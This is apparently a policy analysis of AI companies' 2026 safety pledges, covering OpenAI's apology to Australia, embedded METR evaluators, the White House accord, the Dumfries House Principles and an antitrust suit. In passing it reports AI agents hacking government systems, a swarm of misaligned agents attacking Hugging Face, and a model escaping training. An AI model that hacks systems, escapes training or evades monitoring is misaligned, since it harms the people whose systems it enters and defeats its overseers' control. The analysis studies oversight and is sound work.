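There was already some evidence of the change the week before the hearing, when OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another hack. That was a large improvement on the Medicare case, but the hack also showed that OpenAI's agents were still getting into government systems more than two months after the Hugging Face attack.

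As a test of foreign pressure, this case has an advantage over Italy's block on ChatGPT or Malaysia's on Grok, because OpenAI faced a milder threat than the loss of a market. Australia was considering new regulation, but its government also wanted American AI companies to invest in the country. Concern for its reputation is therefore a more likely motive for OpenAI's apology and change of conduct. OpenAI also told Australia about a breach that the government apparently had not noticed. A company that only wanted to avoid blame might have stayed silent, although it would have looked far worse if the breach had come out another way.

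Australia influenced some of the changes more than others. The local taskforce is clearly a response to Australia. The new rule on notifying victims probably is too, since it directly addresses Albanese's complaint. OpenAI would probably have monitored its training more closely even without the Medicare incident, because it had other reasons to do so, including the Hugging Face attack and the escape in September. The quick warning to New South Wales came before anyone questioned Kwon in parliament, so the publicity in September may have mattered more than the hearing.

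Foreign pressure therefore seems to have changed how OpenAI reports harm more than how it develops models. Prompt reporting is much less of a burden than a pause. A legal duty to report would require little of OpenAI beyond what it had already promised, and it would make rivals do the same. Kwon's own explanation was that a law would set "clear expectations", because the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary actions by itself.

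OpenAI also limited the publicity for its apology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The Straits Times noted that Kwon's seniority showed the company was serious, but that Altman would have attracted more coverage. In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Australia has no independent way to confirm that.

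### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

Employees had asked for action before the companies made most of their new promises. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people from every leading American developer signed an open letter in July (Constantin gives the number as 1,134, perhaps from an earlier count). The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean using AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

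The letter asked for the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Supporting the letter required almost nothing of the companies, because its request was to the government. But executives did learn from it that many of the people they most needed to keep were worried.

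Amodei asked for more in his essay of 12 September. He said he had changed his mind for two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

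He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

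Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for developers to learn much about the dangers from them, so they would have had little use for the extra time.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India, outlined no policy. Google DeepMind did not endorse a slowdown. It kept working on both capabilities and safety controls, and launched a scheme in which evaluators test models without knowing which company made them.

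In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a way to hold models back at certain capability levels unless safety keeps up.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

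OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores despite their commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies' scores would be comparable only if they tested their models on the same text and kept that text out of training.

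Constantin points out that the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman acknowledged that it was a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a commitment like this works only if somebody detects and punishes cheats.

Both chief executives talked about danger and human control when they explained themselves. Neither of the two reasons Amodei gave in September concerned Anthropic's standing abroad. Altman wrote that he loves technology but loves people more. Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to rebuild trust with a foreign public, but he was speaking to that public's representatives. None of these statements rules out reputation as a motive or proves that conviction was one.

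### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei openly claims that one kind of reputation changes what developers do. He calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts staff, and rivals copy it to avoid losing more employees.

In the November essay he says he encourages this by asking each person who accepts a job because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says the race works better when Anthropic is in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

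This is the term R in the decision sum, the gain with staff and customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a practice costs a rival $30 million a year and each researcher is worth $5 million a year to it. The rival should adopt the practice if it would otherwise lose more than six researchers. If ten people say they chose Anthropic for this reason, adoption looks well worth it. If the practice cost $1 billion a year, the rival should adopt it only if it would otherwise lose more than 200 researchers. The mechanism should therefore spread cheap practices and do little for expensive ones, such as long pauses.

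thezvi worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may also exaggerate, citing whatever practice fits its culture and misleading the other company about how much recruits care. If only four of the ten meant it, the other company would pay $30 million to keep researchers worth $20 million, which would be good for safety until the company noticed.

The evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's word. He names no rival, practice or date when he describes it in the essay, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves the industry. He also hears from people who accepted his offer, and not from those who chose a competitor for its pay or computing power. Rivals' records of why candidates turned them down would be much better evidence.

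The public record contains one quick imitation, when Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators within five days of Amodei's essay. The evaluators had not yet arrived at Anthropic, so they could not have attracted recruits there, and Altman's promise looks more like a response to public attention or to OpenAI's own staff. On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI issued a statement that mentioned its own September pause but, according to press accounts, no new one. Both outcomes fit the prediction that less burdensome practices spread more easily, though two cases are very weak evidence.

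Companies can also copy each other's retreats. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta may have done so when they weakened or dropped their promises to pause. If recruits had strongly punished companies for this, we might have expected at least one of the four to keep its promise and advertise that it had.

International standing plays little part in this. The audience is a small group of researchers choosing between a few, mostly American employers. Some of those researchers are foreign, but they care about the practice as employees, and foreign governments have no role in the argument.

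### A call for caution and a sale of shares

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and because Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

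The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace.

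None of this shows that Amodei timed his essays to help the sale. In September, Outlook India found no evidence that he had, and no sign that his warnings had hurt investors' confidence. A chief executive would ask for rules that bind rivals whether he was sincere or calculating.

The delay to pretraining is harder for the critics to explain, because it uses up time that Anthropic could have spent extending its lead. But the company announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, when it could no longer endanger the sale. The shares then rose 15.9% in a day, to $106.45. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. They were already volatile, so a single day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay.

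If investors did reward Anthropic's caution, the result would fit both explanations. Karpf could say that caution had turned out to be good business, as he suspected. Amodei could answer that a race to the top is supposed to work this way, because a rival that sees caution raise a share price has a reason to be cautious too. A delay that made Anthropic lose customers or a large part of its market value would better distinguish the two explanations.

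### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began embedding evaluators on 15 October, about a month after promising to do so. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

Anthropic staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague, except for customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without permission. Anthropic can require it to black out information in narrow categories that the two organisations agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

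METR is the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Organisations in the first get less information but can still publish freely, while those in the second, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

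These terms are far stronger than anything in the White House or Seoul pledges, under which companies mostly judged themselves. But thezvi argues that the developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide and full access is expensive and annoying. The exceptions partly support his argument. Amodei had said that evaluators would help assess how companies train their models, which is harder without knowing how the company designs them.

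For METR's report of 5 November, Anthropic provided internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks, then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

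That project began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so we can't learn from its report how the embedded evaluators' narrower redaction rules will work. Two weeks before Anthropic's listing, METR said publicly that the company had doubled its pace, which was awkward because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. An evaluator there only for show would probably not have published that, though a faster pace may also have appealed to investors.

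Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent without the force of law. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who shares an office with far better-paid company staff may eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

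Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could therefore lose these benefits if it falls out with a company. Anthropic also has some reason to be careful about what it shares with METR, which disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one of them, attackers stole a key to publicly available models.

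OpenAI has been slower. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's matching arrangement as a promise, although both companies had by then also signed a White House accord on independent evaluation. Altman had agreed to the idea in a post within days, but carrying it out takes longer. Anthropic needed a month to arrange desks for six people and settle what they could see.

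## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the pledges other governments sought

Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-page accord, plus a page of signatures, at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump also signed it, as did the heads of Google, Meta, xAI (some accounts call it SpaceXAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. On 4 December, King Charles III hosted several of the same companies at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for AI that they had helped to draft.

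Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia took part in both, so what they would agree to at home and abroad can be compared over the same few months. However, Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was again partly at home in both places.

### Four controls on one page

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each should

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
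2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this, receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

In 2023 all of the companies except xAI had already promised the Biden White House that they would test major new models, partly with outside experts. The third control differs because the outsider examines the company's precautions as well as its models. A model might pass every test for help with biological weapons while the alarm that should go off when it escapes from its training environment is broken, and testing the model more thoroughly wouldn't reveal that. The fourth control also goes beyond the 2023 pledge, which had no commitment about boards.

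The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, though. Both had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, finds that the accord goes little further than frontier developers' existing commitments. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already had internal safety teams. The accord probably required more of xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure linking risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

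The accord has no equivalent of the Seoul pledge's central promise to hold back a model if its risks remain too high. If an auditor reported that a company's alarms worked perfectly but its new model was extremely dangerous, the company would have to act only if its board counted the danger as an "issue" that needs fixing. None of the four controls requires the company to publish the auditor's report.

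Some of the accord's wording is ambiguous. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) notes that companies "should" adopt the four controls, which sounds like advice. But the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with the signatories saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The accord is therefore a promise by its six signatories, but at most a suggestion to the much larger number of companies that deploy other developers' models.

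### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's own leaders. A board committee is a weaker check than an agency, especially at a company whose founder controls enough votes to replace the directors. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told critics that existing laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after someone has suffered harm.

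The lack of a written penalty may matter less at home than it would abroad. In June the administration had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers within an afternoon, and it did not need a broken pledge to do so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later defended export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. A company that embarrassed the White House by ignoring the accord might therefore have reason to fear retaliation. But Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, so he might not care much about a missed audit. B, the penalty for a breach in the decision sum, could be very large or close to zero, depending on Trump's mood.

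It's easier to see why both sides wanted an agreement. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. Eastland reports a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails, and describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. This looks like self-regulation meant to head off government regulation. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when the whole industry had joined, and Zuckerberg stressed that the leaders of every major American lab had committed themselves.

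Pre-emption explains Anthropic's signature less well. Amodei wanted legislation and told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text also allows that turning the controls into law may make sense over time. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which had many of the same elements, and California had passed a law on standards for AI auditors in September.

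The government also compromised. The AI industry had been asking for independent assessors, but administration officials distrusted the groups best placed to do the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. By signing, the companies got the president to endorse a practice that several of them had already adopted or promised. Even a company that expected no reward from voters or foreign governments therefore had a reason to sign.

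### Five promises with dates

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House announced the results, and CNA (2026) reproduced much of the announcement's wording.

| Date | What the companies will do | Strength of the promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Agreed | Only if the company describes the team |
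| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed | Yes, if the company or auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed | Not unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

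The wording is weakest on the board committee, which is supposed to make sure problems get fixed. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Alex LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

Four weeks is very little time to find an auditor, agree on access and protect trade secrets. Anthropic took about a month to bring in six METR staff after promising to, and it had chosen the terms itself. A company that had not begun looking by 3 December could probably meet the deadline only by signing a contract and leaving the details for later. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's arrangement counts, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations and so hasn't been hired in the usual sense.

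The dates are still useful. The Seoul pledge set a deadline for publishing a framework, so researchers could count which signatories had missed it. By February 2027 they should be able to make a similar, if cruder, count for the accord. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due at about the same time, 120 days after 4 October, which will give officials a convenient occasion to name any company that has fallen behind. The count would show only that an auditor exists, and a company could pass by choosing a lenient one.

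### A lawsuit over slowing down together

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, which carries a legal risk for companies that compete with each other. On 18 September, 11 days before the companies signed the accord, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

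American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrain competition. The plaintiffs say the four companies made such an agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and the leaders of the other three agreed with it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the beginnings of the agreement to the July letter in which employees of several developers asked for the means to slow down.

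The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, which CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

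The case depends largely on whether there was any agreement. Several executives publicly praised an essay, but not all of them promised to do anything, and Anthropic later decided on its own to delay its next model. Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they would have to show what better model subscribers would otherwise have had, which seems very hard. But the damages could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable. They lose $240 million a year, and because antitrust law triples the damages of successful private plaintiffs, the companies would owe $720 million for each year.

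The suit complicates efforts to get developers to make stronger promises. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a promise of safety solves the dilemma because it takes effect only if the rival makes it too. But a promise to slow down if a rival does is also the kind that looks most like an illegal agreement. At a 50% risk of disaster, two committed developers in the model earn 50 each and two uncommitted ones earn 37.5 each, so an expected legal cost of more than 12.5 each would remove the reason to commit. A company can still promise to slow down alone without this legal risk, but that promise puts it at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

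Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's sentence about regular meetings might work as that waiver, in which case it could be the most important part of the document. Crowell & Moring, however, thinks the same sentence may raise antitrust concerns.

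Each reading could be right about a different kind of plaintiff. Companies that meet because the president asked them to can reasonably hope that his administration won't sue them for it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law, also helps lead the task force. But private subscribers brought this lawsuit, and a one-page accord doesn't change the statute they rely on. The subject of the meetings matters too, because an agreement on how to audit a model is much easier to defend than one on how fast to improve it, and the accord doesn't mention pace. The accord therefore offers some protection for common safety standards but very little for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed.

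### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

King Charles brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. He warned them of "existential dangers" if AI fell into the wrong hands. Huang opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company should be responsible for deploying its technology safely. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions and published the resulting text on 4 December.

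Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) describes each of the ten principles, which start from the idea that AI is an essential engine of human progress. They include caution at the frontier and AI that serves people and the environment and is safe, honest and transparent by design. Several are about society more than safety: AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should create opportunities for dignified work and better education for young and disadvantaged people. It would be difficult to show that a developer had broken any of these.

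A few passages of the text are more specific. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) quotes the line that "technical power confers no right to govern". The text says that humans must actually make decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, and not just sign off on them. It also supports absolute limits on biological weapons, on AI that copies itself without human help and on attacks on critical systems. But these limits are to come from an international agreement, so the companies are asking governments to set them and aren't promising to observe any in the meantime. The text also says that people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held responsible, though the published accounts don't explain by whom.

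Press reports disagree on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to "signatories", while LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the principles, and Freedom Bunker reports that none formally signed. Ditchley's launch announcement, carried by IT-Online (2026), supports the LBC and Freedom Bunker accounts. It describes discussions, a framework "to guide choices" and an aim that is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", but doesn't mention signing or name any signatory. A charity that had obtained signatures from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia would almost certainly have advertised them, so the companies agreed to the principles without signing them. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies' help with the drafting and presence at the reception showed voluntary support.

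The four companies that also signed the accord took part in the drafting, as did Microsoft and Amazon. Representatives of Salesforce and the chip designer Arm came to the reception, as did Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Demis Hassabis represented Google DeepMind, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's work with governments, represented OpenAI. Nvidia sent someone other than Huang. He had appeared before a US Senate committee the day before, so his absence is weak evidence of what he thinks of the principles.

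The published lists of participants don't include Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. It isn't known whether these developers refused or were never invited.

WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes Andrew Rogoyski, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, who says executives helped the king write the principles because of the glamour of the palace and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. This is about as close as the public record comes to a pledge made purely for reputation, because Charles can't offer a contract or impose a fine. The appeal to reputation got companies to attend and agree to a text, but not to sign it or accept any date. The prime minister's presence complicates this interpretation, because he can offer contracts and impose fines.

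Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but criticised governments. He told the BBC that companies were warning of existential risks from their own products while governments offered them tax breaks and data centres.

### What governments asked of each other

In the same months, some 20 countries and the European Union made an appeal on AI at the United Nations, and the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about it. Companies were not parties to either, so neither committed developers to anything. One advantage of the dialogue over the accord and the Dumfries House Principles is that it includes China. The kind of slowdown that Anthropic described in June would need developers in several countries to take part, and no pledge by American companies can ensure that.

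Chinese state media had complained about China's exclusion before the accord existed. In September, Amodei published an essay that proposed slowing down and included a wish to widen America's lead. China Daily objected to the proposal, saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The objection also applies to the accord, since only American companies signed it, although it never claimed to be a global framework. Chinese state media also accepted the need to monitor AI because humans could lose control of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

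Britain has the most ambitious plan. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in January 2027. Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at their summit in Manchester that November.

A G20 agreement would include both China, which did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, and the United States, which refused to sign the one in Paris in 2025. It would be hard to find a text that both would accept now. The G20 works by consensus and can't make law, and Putnam's account of two-level negotiations implies a weak document, because every leader would have to be able to get it accepted at home. Trump's accord shows roughly how much he would tolerate in September, which was controls that companies run themselves, with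 no penalty. The limits on weapons and self-copying in the Dumfries House Principles could give negotiators a starting point, and the companies that helped draft them would find it embarrassing to lobby against them in Manchester.

### Firmer at home, broader abroad

The table compares the two sets of promises.

| | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The president, who can punish or reward the companies | A foreign king, who can't |
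| How companies agreed | Six executives signed | Companies helped to draft the text and agreed to it, but did not sign |
| Main subject | How a company monitors its own models | What AI should do for people and who should control it |
| Typical wording | Companies should do four specific things and are "committed" to them | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design |
| Dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
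| Outside check | An auditor who reports to the board | None |
| Worst dangers | Monitor models for them | Absolute limits, once governments agree on them |
| Decisions to kill | Not among the four controls | Must remain human |
| Stated penalty | None | None |

The companies made firmer promises at home, in the White House accord, than they did abroad. Only the accord has signatures, dates and an outside check. The Dumfries House Principles cover more subjects and go further on what AI must never do, but each company can decide what the principles require it to do.

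The line on decisions to kill is the most revealing. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it insisted on an exception for fully autonomous weapons in a military contract. In December, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell or have agreed to sell AI to the American military, accepted a similar idea as a principle in London. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement already rules out autonomous weapons, so it may have conceded nothing. For Google and Microsoft, it would be a considerable promise if anyone could enforce it, but nobody can, so they could please a British audience without testing the principle in Washington.

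Companies have made firmer promises to some foreign audiences than to the White House. These audiences have more power than the king and the charity that the principles came from. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code must give a regulator their frameworks and model reports, and since August that regulator has been able to fine them. OpenAI promised an Australian inquiry that it would notify victims of a breach immediately, which the victims can check. Like Trump, these audiences can create difficulties for a company, or at least embarrass it in a public hearing.

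Meta is the best candidate for a company that responds mainly to its home government. It refused the EU code in July 2025, signed Trump's accord 14 months later and was not on the lists for Buckingham Palace. But the accord is a single page with no fines attached, so a company that dislikes legal risk would have made the same choices. Amazon and Microsoft did the opposite, agreeing to the principles in London without signing in Washington. Nearly two dozen executives attended the White House lunch, but only six companies signed. If Trump asked only some of those present to sign, a missing signature may just mean that the company wasn't asked.

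## How AI differs from arms control, climate and finance

The lack of a formal penalty can't fully explain why developers lose so little when they break a safety promise. King Charles can't fine a developer that ignores the Dumfries House Principles, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, can't fine anyone either, and money still flows away from the countries it names.

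Microsoft asked experts on several international bodies what lessons those bodies offer for AI. Its *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that which functions to borrow matters more than which institution AI most resembles. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, but the advice is sensible, because successful regimes attach consequences to a bad reputation in quite different ways.

| | New START | Montreal Protocol | FATF grey list | Seoul pledge |
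|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | Two states | Nearly every state | States | Companies |
| What counts as failure | Exceeding a number | Staying outside without meeting the controls | Weak controls on dirty money | Publishing no framework; beyond that, mostly the company's own judgement |
| Who finds out | The other side's inspectors and satellites | The members, from reported data | Evaluators | Anyone who reads what the company publishes |
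| What follows | The other side stops cooperating | Members refuse to trade | Banks and investors pull back | Criticism |

### Counting warheads

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. In some inspections, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them.

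The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and a fixed number, though inaccurate, left little to argue about.

A country that cheated on New START risked losing the other side's cooperation. When Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, the United States stopped too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials later found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Reputation explains at most part of this restraint. Both countries had planned their forces around the limits, and each could have answered a build-up with its own. Russia offered to keep observing the limits informally after the treaty expired, but the United States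 didn't respond (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of which also warm the climate. Its *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from countries outside the treaty starting in 1990, and exports to those countries starting in 1993. Later amendments extended the bans to other chemicals.

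These rules are hard to evade because the right to trade depends more on complying with the controls than on signing the treaty. A member that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so it can't join the treaty, skip the costly controls and keep trading as before. An outsider can trade freely if the members find that it fully complies and has submitted the data to prove it.

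The pressure to join grows as more countries do. Suppose a country makes $100 million a year from exporting these chemicals, and complying with the treaty would cost it $40 million (the figures are invented). If members buy a quarter of its exports, staying out costs it $25 million in lost export income, so it stays out. Once members buy half, the loss rises to $50 million and joining is cheaper. When it joins, its own market closes to the remaining outsiders, which gives them more reason to join.

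*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed eight treaty regimes and found that no country had ever withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, which bans trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls. The United States has twice moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, which has no such ban. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 Paris parties had submitted the emissions plans due that February. This comparison isn't a fair test of trade bans, because replacing some industrial chemicals is much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

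In AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's power to keep a model off its market. But buyers elsewhere don't have to follow an EU ban, so the developer could still sell the model outside the EU.

### Warning banks about a country

FATF's "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The listing doesn't restrict any transaction, but banks that deal with a listed country may face more checks and more trouble with their own regulators, so some stop doing business there. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk.

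In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect, but one had found that bank inflows fell by around 15% to 16%. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion in a quarter would lose $7.6 billion of inflows by Kida and Paetzold's estimate and at most $2.6 billion by Lagarda and Verastegui's.

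The newer estimate is probably lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing. Banks often react earlier, while FATF is still evaluating the country. Countries also get onto the list because their controls are weak, which might have put investors off anyway. Even the lower figure is a large penalty for a public warning, and only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return when a country leaves the list.

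The Future of Life Institute also grades AI developers publicly, but a company that buys from a developer with an F usually risks nothing by ignoring the grade. A grey list of AI developers would hurt them more if their customers, insurers or cloud providers had to answer to a regulator for dealing with a careless one. Even then, the list might not make AI safer. Lagarda and Verastegui measured flows of money and caution that their results don't show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering.

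### Companies as independent powers

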